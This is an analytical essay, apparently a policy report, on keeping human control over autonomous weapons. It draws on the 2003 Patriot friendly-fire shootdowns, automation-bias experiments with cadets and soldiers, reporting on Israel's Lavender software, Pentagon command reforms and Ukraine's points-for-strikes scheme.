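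According to Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, David Petraeus, a retired US general, and a co-author argue that commanders will need to write orders that specify permitted and prohibited actions, geographic boundaries, time limits and conditions for aborting, and to plan for lost communications. Such orders take more foresight than orders to soldiers. A soldier who found a tank beside a clinic would hesitate even without an instruction about clinics, but an autonomous swarm might not.

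Losing the link to a weapon matters less when the target is stationary. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones could then adjust their course, rank targets and detonate by themselves after losing the signal. Parked bombers were unlikely to leave in the last seconds of a flight, so the operators' choice stayed valid. Approval to strike moving tanks should expire quickly, and the software should enforce the time limit because operators may be unable to contact the weapon to withdraw approval.

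Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement process instead of focusing so heavily on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Commanders at different levels would then know what they had to decide before allowing the weapon's use. This would help the brigade, whose rules don't specify who should have considered the village. But decisions made before launch can replace supervision only if they cover what might change afterwards, and a reasonable officer could easily miss something, as the scattered formation shows.

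#### Delegating to junior officers

Faster approval also helps. If letting a company commander approve the strike saved eight minutes, the swarm would arrive after 12 minutes instead of 20. The tanks could then be anywhere within an area of 113 square kilometres, which would not include the village. A company commander may be close enough to know which roads the tanks are likely to take. But a company rarely has its own lawyer or much of an intelligence staff, so perhaps nobody there would know about the village.

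Better communications can instead push decisions up the chain of command. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, from the US Marine Corps University, warns that leaders who can watch a battle in real time may concentrate too many decisions at the political or strategic level. If senior officers approve every strike while the network works, junior officers will have had little practice when jamming forces them to take over, which is when the decisions are hardest.

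The division commander also needs to know how much decision-making the order hands over. A general may let captains approve strikes, expecting them to choose the targets. If a captain then launches a weapon that selects its own targets, the general has delegated that choice to software, perhaps without realising it. To prevent this, the general could let captains approve attacks on targets they have seen but require a colonel's approval for any weapon that will search for targets.

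#### Fighting alongside allies

Coalitions rely heavily on authority given in advance, because each country brings its own laws and restrictions. In NATO air operations, a national representative, often called the "red card holder", can refuse to let their country's forces take part in a strike. The veto works well when staff know the target. If a swarm may select its target after launch, the representative has to judge every target it might select, and an objection has no effect once the communications link has failed.

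Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, is more optimistic. Roorda concludes that weapons which carry out targeting tasks without direct human input can be lawful in many situations, if states follow steps like NATO's and people still make the critical decisions under "the conditions ruling at the time". In a coalition, however, the ally that controls the swarm may not know all of those conditions. Another ally may have learned that refugees have reached the village, and rules on sharing intelligence may delay the message.

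The 2023 directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to write doctrine for using autonomous weapons in operations with allies, but sets no rules for those operations itself. At a minimum, allies would need to agree on which modes each country permits and who may authorise them. They would also have to tell one another where their vehicles are, because several NATO members have used the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, which Russia also uses, and a weapon could mistake an ally's tank for a Russian one.

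Command responsibility is harder to apply in a coalition, because a commander may direct another country's soldiers without having the power to punish them. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to effective control.

### A headquarters that would buy drones and prepare crews

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to narrow the gap between the services and the combatant commands. On 30 September 2026 he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

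The Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the services' powers to buy equipment and prepare forces. US Special Operations Command, which Congress ordered the Pentagon to create in 1986, already combines the roles of a service and a combatant command. The 2023 directive gives its commander the same design and testing duties as the services, as well as the duties every combatant commander has when weapons are used. Punaro (2026), in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command*, sees the department facing much the same question now as in 1986, which is how to organise itself around a capability that has become central to war.

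A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. Under the November memo that Vincent obtained, Project Agincourt's staff were to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December 2026 and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". But a secretary can delegate only powers that the office holds, and a successor could withdraw them. A command that relied on delegated powers might therefore need separate agreements with each service, which would make it harder to trace who had approved a purchase or a training standard.

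The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar headquarters in its defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to nine. The Arms Control Association describes this Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command as mandated, but the committee's own summary uses the word "permitting". Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* likewise says the Pentagon would decide whether to create it. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up funds depend on a separate budget bill that Congress may not pass.

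#### The case for joining buyer and user

Senate staff based their argument for a new unmanned systems command on Replicator, the Pentagon's earlier drone initiative. One staffer told reporters that the Pentagon had bought equipment under Replicator without settling how to form units and deliver them coherently to combatant commanders, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Each service had also developed drones separately for its own missions. The staff expected the new command to eventually hand the work of preparing drone forces back to the services.

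A joint headquarters could preserve knowledge that now gets lost. If the Senate committee's bill became law, a four-star general would lead the command, according to Novelly (2026) in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. If crews reported that they could not recognise buses at dusk, that general could restrict the munition's use, change the training and pay for a better camera. Congress would also know to question that general.

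#### The case against

The Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), an advocacy group for the Air Force and Space Force, opposes the Senate's plan. AFA (2026) argues that drone aircraft belong with other aircraft, and that a command built around one kind of technology would slow development. David Deptula, a retired general who heads the association's research institute, warns that autonomous systems could become "separated from the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". The association has an interest in keeping aircraft under the Air Force, but Deptula's warning deserves attention regardless.

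Under the Senate text, the new command would handle "operational employment through other combatant commands", so a general in Europe might approve an attack with a swarm whose software, crews and tactics came from the new headquarters. The services would still be involved, because each will set up a component command for the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The people who know the weapon would still be separate from those who order its use, though the division would fall in a different place.

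Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, has set up its own autonomous warfare command. Its commander told senators he wanted to develop and field forces tailored to his mission, including autonomous systems, Joint Base San Antonio reported. That could help the officers who order attacks in the region understand their weapons better, but it could also add another set of tactics and training for the new headquarters to reconcile.

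Separate organisations also check one another. An army tester can warn a combatant command that a planned use exceeds a munition's limits, and the command can refuse a munition that the army favours. If both worked in one headquarters, their objections could go to a general whose success depends on getting drones into use quickly. Combining design, training and user feedback therefore looks more promising than putting approval under the same headquarters as well. The Senate bill would go further and give the command special powers over testing.

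The 2023 directive would need an amendment too. It requires the services, Special Operations Command, and the Pentagon's agencies and field activities to submit weapons for senior review. If the Autonomous Warfare Command starts buying its own weapons before the Pentagon adds it to the directive, no clause will clearly require its commander to submit them.

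## Why can supervisors have authority to intervene and still not use it?

A person with clear authority to stop a weapon may still let it fire because they trust the machine, lack the time to check it, or do not realise that they are making the decision. All three factors played a part when US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, killing three aviators.

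Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so hesitating permits a launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought the automatic mode's logic unsuitable for the lower, more crowded airspace that Patriot defends.

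### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. Patriot sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

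The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning. The Patriot battery could also have queried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They knew little about what else was in the sky.

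The rule that classified the Tornado as a missile was also too broad. It covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land matched it. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

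The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including crew training and the routes planners gave returning aircraft. US Central Command found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Hawley explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready".

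On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 jets were returning to their carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre accepted the report, and seconds later a second battery concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". Two Patriot missiles were launched, and the Navy pilot Lieutenant Nathan White was killed.

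Central Command's summary states that the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so under the safeguard that commanders had added ten days earlier, this order caused the first available launcher to fire. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

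The accounts also differ on what the operators saw. Central Command concluded that they mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false track, and that the interceptor homed in on the jet when there was no missile there. Either way, the two batteries' agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not destroying the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

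### What the Army had prepared its crews for

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic procedures were much better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

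Training had the same emphasis. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's reputation was high, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them for less time.

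| Cause | Shootdown | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Both | Training and doctrine |
| Crews had little practice in recognising false alarms | Tornado | Training |
| Crews were less experienced than before | Both | Staffing |
| The battery lacked communications equipment and IFF codes | Tornado | Deployment planning |
| The classification rule was too broad | Tornado | Software settings |
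| Returning a launcher to "ready" could fire it | F/A-18 | Procedures and system design |

Hawley had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 working paper. He reports that a member of the Army's investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that happened. His account of his own vindication deserves some caution, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training.

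The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If the war's nine missiles had been spread evenly over 60 Patriot units and 30 days, each unit would have faced one every 200 days. A crew could easily serve through the whole war without seeing a real missile, yet have only a minute to decide whether a symbol on the screen was one.

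### What changed after 2003

The first remedy was to take the decision away from the crews. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected pilots, but a ballistic missile can arrive before a crew obtains permission. By Hawley's account, Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

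The Royal Air Force's commander recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting the Tornado with a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control of Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training.

The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire, added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not substantially longer, and that soldiers still left their posts before becoming truly proficient. Operational tests still produced similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

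### How much can one supervisor review?

Patriot crews had long quiet periods. A supervisor of many drones may have the opposite problem, and simple arithmetic shows when it begins:

supervisors needed = weapons × requests per weapon per minute × minutes of review per request

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that 20 weapons each ask for a decision once every ten minutes, and that a proper review takes one minute:

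20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2 supervisors

Both supervisors would be busy all the time. A single supervisor would get two requests a minute and could spend at most 30 seconds on each.

No office has to decide that 30 seconds is enough. Two supervisors on duty around the clock work a total of 336 hours a week, which takes seven people at 48 hours each, before anyone is ill or on leave. If the personnel office funds four posts, the unit will usually have one supervisor on duty. Other ordinary decisions have similar effects:

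| Illustrative decision or event | Requests per minute | Supervisors on duty | Most time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit follows its plan | 2 | 2 | 60 s |
| The personnel office funds too few posts | 2 | 1 | 30 s |
| A commander launches 40 weapons instead of 20 | 4 | 2 | 30 s |
| An enemy column arrives, and each weapon asks every two minutes | 10 | 2 | 12 s |
| The unit adds a third supervisor to the original plan | 2 | 3 | 90 s |

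Even the original plan is too tight, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, averaging two a minute, about one minute in seven will bring four or more. A third supervisor would give the unit some slack but would look idle for a third of the time, which makes the post easy to cut.

When supervisors are overloaded, a weapon that needs approval waits and may lose its target, but a weapon that fires unless somebody objects goes ahead with the attacks that nobody had time to review.

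The formula counts only the time a supervisor spends on requests. It would have counted almost no work for a Patriot crew in 2003, though the crew still had to stay alert and understand what was flying around them. An army that staffs its control stations by the formula alone could therefore have too few supervisors during a battle, and those supervisors could be bored the rest of the time.

### What experiments show about trust in software

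Researchers distinguish automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Both are dangerous in a supervisor, and training against one could make the other worse.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either thoroughly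 tested or still in testing, and was randomly correct or incorrect.

When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

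These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes. They still suggest a risk for military training, because a short introduction to AI might make operators more trusting before further experience makes them more careful. But this is a guess, because the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

#### Cadets and serving soldiers

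Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were suitable participants because identifying aircraft from a few features requires no military expertise. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

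| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials in which the AI disagreed with them | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of the same trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets were about half as likely as civilians to make an error by following the AI, but just as likely to reject its good advice. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the AI was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference among civilians.

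West Point's training may explain the cadets' caution, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets answered three years after the civilians, did much better in the practice rounds and knew more about AI. The estimates in the last row adjust for practice scores and AI background but not for the three-year gap. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none had yet served as an officer.

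The largest test of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel, using a close replica of a real targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

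The result is good evidence against assuming that soldiers defer to a machine just because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they check targets well, because the study compared software with human analysts. A soldier who approved nearly everything from both sources would show no special bias towards software.

Other military research leaves similar uncertainty. In a pilot study using realistic simulations, the Australian Army Research Centre found that people may not always consider an AI system's advice. The Centre recommended more tightly controlled experiments and set out to run them in a later project. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two US war colleges in October 2023 to study what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, which may differ from how they would act at a control station.

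#### How far the results carry over to combat

The aircraft experiments probably make people look more independent than they would be in service. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, and people often stick to an answer they have given. The Patriot crew, by contrast, saw the system's classification first. If there is time, an army could copy the experiment by having operators record their own judgment before the software shows its classification.

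The experimental advice was also wrong about half the time, so the researchers probably saw more vigilance than people would show with fielded software. Testers who insert extra faults have the same problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate.

The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, so the experiment could not show what happens late in a long, quiet shift. It also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. Participants in any experiment know that researchers are studying their decisions, which may make them more careful than a tired crew at night.

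### Israel's target-recommendation software

The best-known allegation of hasty approval concerns Lavender, decision-support software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* states that Israel is not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza.

Fortune (2024) reported that +972 and its sister publication Local Call published their first long account of Lavender in April 2024. The account described software that had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects. An extract in Longreads (2024) states that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had selected someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One unnamed source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising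 a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) disputed reports that two systems, Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel"), autonomously select targets for strikes.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, finds that the two accounts partly agree, since both include software that gathers information and a person who acts on it. The key question is whether an analyst properly examined each target after the software's initial assessment. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders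 would accept.

The public evidence is inconclusive. Anonymous insiders may know what happened in their own units but not in others, and the IDF has an interest in denying carelessness. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would help, but the IDF is not known to have published any.

The time spent reviewing each name greatly affects the total workload. Suppose software produces 30,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review them in about 167 hours, or three weeks of eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, the same list would take 5,000 hours. To do proper reviews in the same time, an army would need 30 times as many analysts or a much shorter list.

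If analysts did approve targets in 20 seconds, as reported, automation bias may not be the reason. The +972 report describes a policy that allowed officers to skip the checks. An analyst could distrust Lavender, as the soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* distrusted their software, and still approve a target in 20 seconds because a commander had decided this was enough. In that case, training analysts to be sceptical would do little unless the commander also gave them time and permission to reject targets.

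Even a careful analyst can judge only what the software presents. War on the Rocks (2026) calls one version of this problem a "triage trap". The software filters out the alternatives and shows the commander a single "best" target, so the commander never learns there was another choice.

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets software can find than about bias. In one hypothetical, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while software finds 50 a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. An army that hired enough analysts to check all 50 properly would make fewer mistakes, but it could also destroy far more than before.

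### Would people do better without automation?

People also kill their own side when no automated system has given them wrong information, as The War Zone's history of friendly-fire shootdowns shows. In 1994 two US fighter pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Defense Science Board's review of Patriot includes a third incident from the 2003 war, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because it seemed to be an enemy missile site.

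People sometimes disbelieve a machine that is correct. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Better training in when to believe Aegis might have saved the passengers, although more human control over the decision would not have.

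Patriot's record looks good or bad depending on whether its friendly-fire shootdowns are compared with sorties or with engagements. It shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft the same crews would have shot down, or how many missiles they would have missed, without automation.

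Individual human approval is too slow for some kinds of missile defence. If 12 missiles arrived together, a crew had 90 seconds to engage them, and each approval took 15 seconds, the crew could approve only six launches and the other six missiles would get through. Although Hawley has criticised how the Army used Patriot for decades, he accepts that defending against such an attack requires a high level of automation and that operators who interfere too much could make the defence fail.

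This is a strong argument for having an automatic mode, but not for leaving it on. A commander could keep Patriot in semi-automatic mode while many friendly aircraft are flying and switch to automatic when warned of a large missile attack. A commander could also allow automatic fire only at tracks that no aircraft could produce. That rule might have saved the Tornado, but it might not have saved the F/A-18, which the system had reported as a ballistic missile. Crews would still need to practise recognising false tracks and to know exactly which order makes the weapon fire.

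The argument that people are too slow to intervene is much weaker for a munition that searches for vehicles, because it can often circle for another minute while someone checks the image. If its supervisor is short of time, the more likely reason is that the army assigned too few people or launched too many weapons, and a commander can change either.

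## What do military organisations reward?

Strikes, deliveries and days saved appear in reports, but a wrong strike that a supervisor prevented usually does not. A commander who launches fewer drones so that each supervisor has time to check the targets gives up results that superiors can count. People can therefore weaken human control without breaking any rule, by doing more of what brings them money, promotion or praise.

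In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that when some parts of a job are easy to measure and others are not, a bonus for the measured work draws effort away from the rest. In their model, an employer can sometimes get better results from a flat salary.

### Delivery dates and accidents that never happened

Suppose two programme offices each have to deliver 2,000 loitering munitions by 1 June. One delivers on time. The other discovers that its munitions sometimes ignore stop commands, repairs the fault and delivers three months late. The delay is obvious, while nobody can identify the people who would have died without the repair.

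Pentagon leaders are increasing the rewards for on-time delivery. In a memo on weapons buying quoted by DefenseScoop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised "broken incentives that reward completely satisfying every requirement" at the expense of timely delivery. His criticism has merit, because a weapon that meets every specification but arrives five years late may be useless. Under his reforms, a portfolio acquisition executive oversees each group of related programmes. According to the law firm Steptoe, these executives will serve at least four years, with pay linked to on-time delivery and scorecards grading their portfolios. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a leaked memo also promised rewards for contractors who deliver on time.

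The four-year terms may matter as much as the pay. An executive who leaves after two years can take credit for an early delivery and let a successor deal with the faults, while one who stays is more likely to hear about them from the crews. Scorecards could also help if they recorded how often typical operators stopped a wrong attack in trials. But the U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published with the memo, calls for a "mandate to accept more risk" and a move away from "a culture of compliance".

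Targets for the number of weapons fielded have a similar effect. In July 2025 Hegseth directed that every US Army squad have small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal year 2026, as Breaking Defense reported. The Army could meet that target without checking whether each squad had a soldier who had practised using the drones under jamming. Hegseth's memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025), did call for drones in all relevant combat training the following year, but it also stated that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". An officer who reads that will probably expect superiors to notice too much caution more than too little.

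### A navy built around ships and aircraft

Older rewards can hold back autonomous systems. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) examines why the US Navy has researched robotic vessels and aircraft for decades but turned few of them into full programmes. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials. Their findings come from a classified March 2025 report, so they predate the Navy's latest reorganisation.

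For over a decade, senior Navy leaders had recognised that robotic systems needed a different organisation. However, priorities shifted as leaders changed. In 2021 the Navy published a plan to overcome these barriers, but by March 2025 it had not made the changes.

Robotic systems also had to compete for money with crewed ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, many of which are priority programmes. GAO found that this left little funding for the robotic systems. An admiral may protect a destroyer's budget without being hostile to robots, because the destroyer has a crew, a shipyard and a known use, while the robotic boat may still be an experiment.

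The Navy's separate organisations for air, surface and undersea warfare made this worse. Robotic systems depend on sensors and control software that could serve all three, and GAO warned that a focus on single platforms can hide how widely the Navy needs such a technology. Boats, submarines and aircraft might all use a secure link for stop commands, for example, but each programme would benefit from letting another pay for it.

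Resistance of this kind can protect human control for a while, because a weapon still in development cannot strike the wrong target. But some robotic systems reach sailors anyway, through experiments and urgent purchases, and they may arrive before anyone is responsible for doctrine and training. Navy officials told the auditors that undefined responsibilities continued to cause inefficiency and confusion, a problem GAO had also reported in 2022. The audit dealt mainly with purchasing and organisation, so applying its findings to human control is an inference. If a squadron receives armed drone boats and no office is responsible for deciding when a sailor must take over from the software, each crew will probably make its own rule.

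Promotion prospects affect which officers want responsibility for human control over autonomous weapons. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argued that peacetime innovation depends on senior officers creating a path to promotion for younger ones who practise the new kind of warfare. US naval aviation had such a path after 1926, when Congress reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators. In contrast, the US Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that the Air Force had promoted drone pilots at lower rates than other officers, partly because commanders had sent less competitive pilots to the job. Ambitious officers who expect similarly poor prospects will avoid the units that most need experienced people to write their procedures.

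The Navy has begun to respond, creating an enlisted speciality in robotics in 2024 and putting the buying of robotic systems under a single portfolio executive in 2025. It agreed orally with GAO's three recommendations, which include defining who is responsible for what, but GAO still lists all three as open. A single buyer should make it easier to fund a common stop control, although somebody still has to decide how crews will use it.

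### Ukraine's points for verified strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, links rewards to combat results much more directly. Units upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the military's battlefield software, and analysts verify each claim. A claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Points go to units rather than individuals. Units spend them on equipment in an online store, Brave1 Market, and the state pays the manufacturer.

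Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), a legal analysis by the US Army colonel Ronald Alcala, collected values from press reports:

| Verified result or purchase | Points |
|---|---|
| Wounding an enemy soldier | 8 |
| Killing an enemy soldier | 12 |
| Killing a drone operator | 25 |
| Damaging a tank | 20 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 |
| Capturing a soldier with a drone's help | 120 |
| Price of a basic attack drone | 1.3 |
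| Price of a large "Vampire" drone | 43 |

At these rates, killing one soldier pays for about nine basic drones. Ukraine now keeps the values secret and often changes them. Killing a soldier once earned two points, then six, then 12 after Russia began relying on small infantry groups. On 4 December 2026, the defence ministry announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

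The scheme has grown to include more than 400 combat units, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that the store had delivered over 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026, though units can also buy there with ordinary money. Goods in stock arrive in about eight days, Mukhina (2026) reported for the news site Euromaidan Press.

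#### What the scheme does well

Units that use equipment effectively get more of it, and they choose what suits their part of the front. The ministry can redirect effort within days by changing a point value. It also learns which products work in combat and uses those data to set requirements for central purchases. Public rankings encourage weaker units to learn from stronger ones. Soldiers who spoke to the BBC for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* had mixed views, but one said the rewards motivated exhausted troops when little else did.

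The videos may even strengthen accountability. Two US military lawyers argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that a permanent record can deter war crimes and help investigators. Few armies collect evidence of individual strikes on this scale. But the lawyers concede that reporting on the scheme doesn't make clear whether units must submit all their footage. If they don't have to, they could leave out doubtful attacks.

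#### What the points might distort

A soldier told the BBC that units wasted time claiming one another's hits and struck already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Destroying a damaged tank can make military sense because the enemy might repair it, so the second complaint is hard for outsiders to judge. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) relates such behaviour to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Several drones may chase one valuable target while less visible work, such as repair, goes unrewarded.

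Commanders dispute that points drive their decisions. In The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025), Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads one of the most successful drone regiments, says his troops sometimes have orders to destroy low-scoring targets and that the task comes before the points. Another commander in the article says the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Both accounts are plausible, but successful commanders have little reason to report that their own units chase points.

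The hardest cases for human control are those in which an operator is unsure. The Washington Post describes a video that a brigade submitted for points. A Russian soldier notices the drone only when it has almost reached him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run, and then the picture cuts out. He may have been panicking or starting to surrender, and by then the operator may have been unable to turn the drone away. Alcala finds that the scheme appears lawful, because it rewards attacks the law already permits, but warns that rewards could influence how soldiers react to ambiguity or doubt.

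The reward for captures has the opposite effect. A capture earns 120 points and a kill earns 12, so trying to capture a soldier earns more on average than killing him if the attempt has a better than one in ten chance of success. However, none of the reported point values is for cancelling a doubtful attack. Such a reward would be hard to design because analysts can verify that a tank burned but would struggle to verify that a cancelled attack would have been a mistake. Units could also stage cancellations to collect points.

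The scheme may also promote autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, told The Guardian that Ukraine was encouraging the use of drones in which AI recommends targets and steers the last moments of flight. An "innovation multiplier" now gives extra points for new uses of unmanned systems, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*. The rewards could also affect future software. Ukraine trains target-recognition systems on about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from DELTA, Averre reports. If units mainly upload successful strikes, the collection will contain too few mistakes for software and its testers to learn from.

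### Companies that have to grow

Investors also give weapons companies reasons to hurry. Venture capital funds expect most of the companies they back to fail, so the survivors have to grow enormously. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and wants to triple its $100 million. If seven companies fail and two only return the original investment, the last must return $280 million, or 28 times the fund's investment in it.

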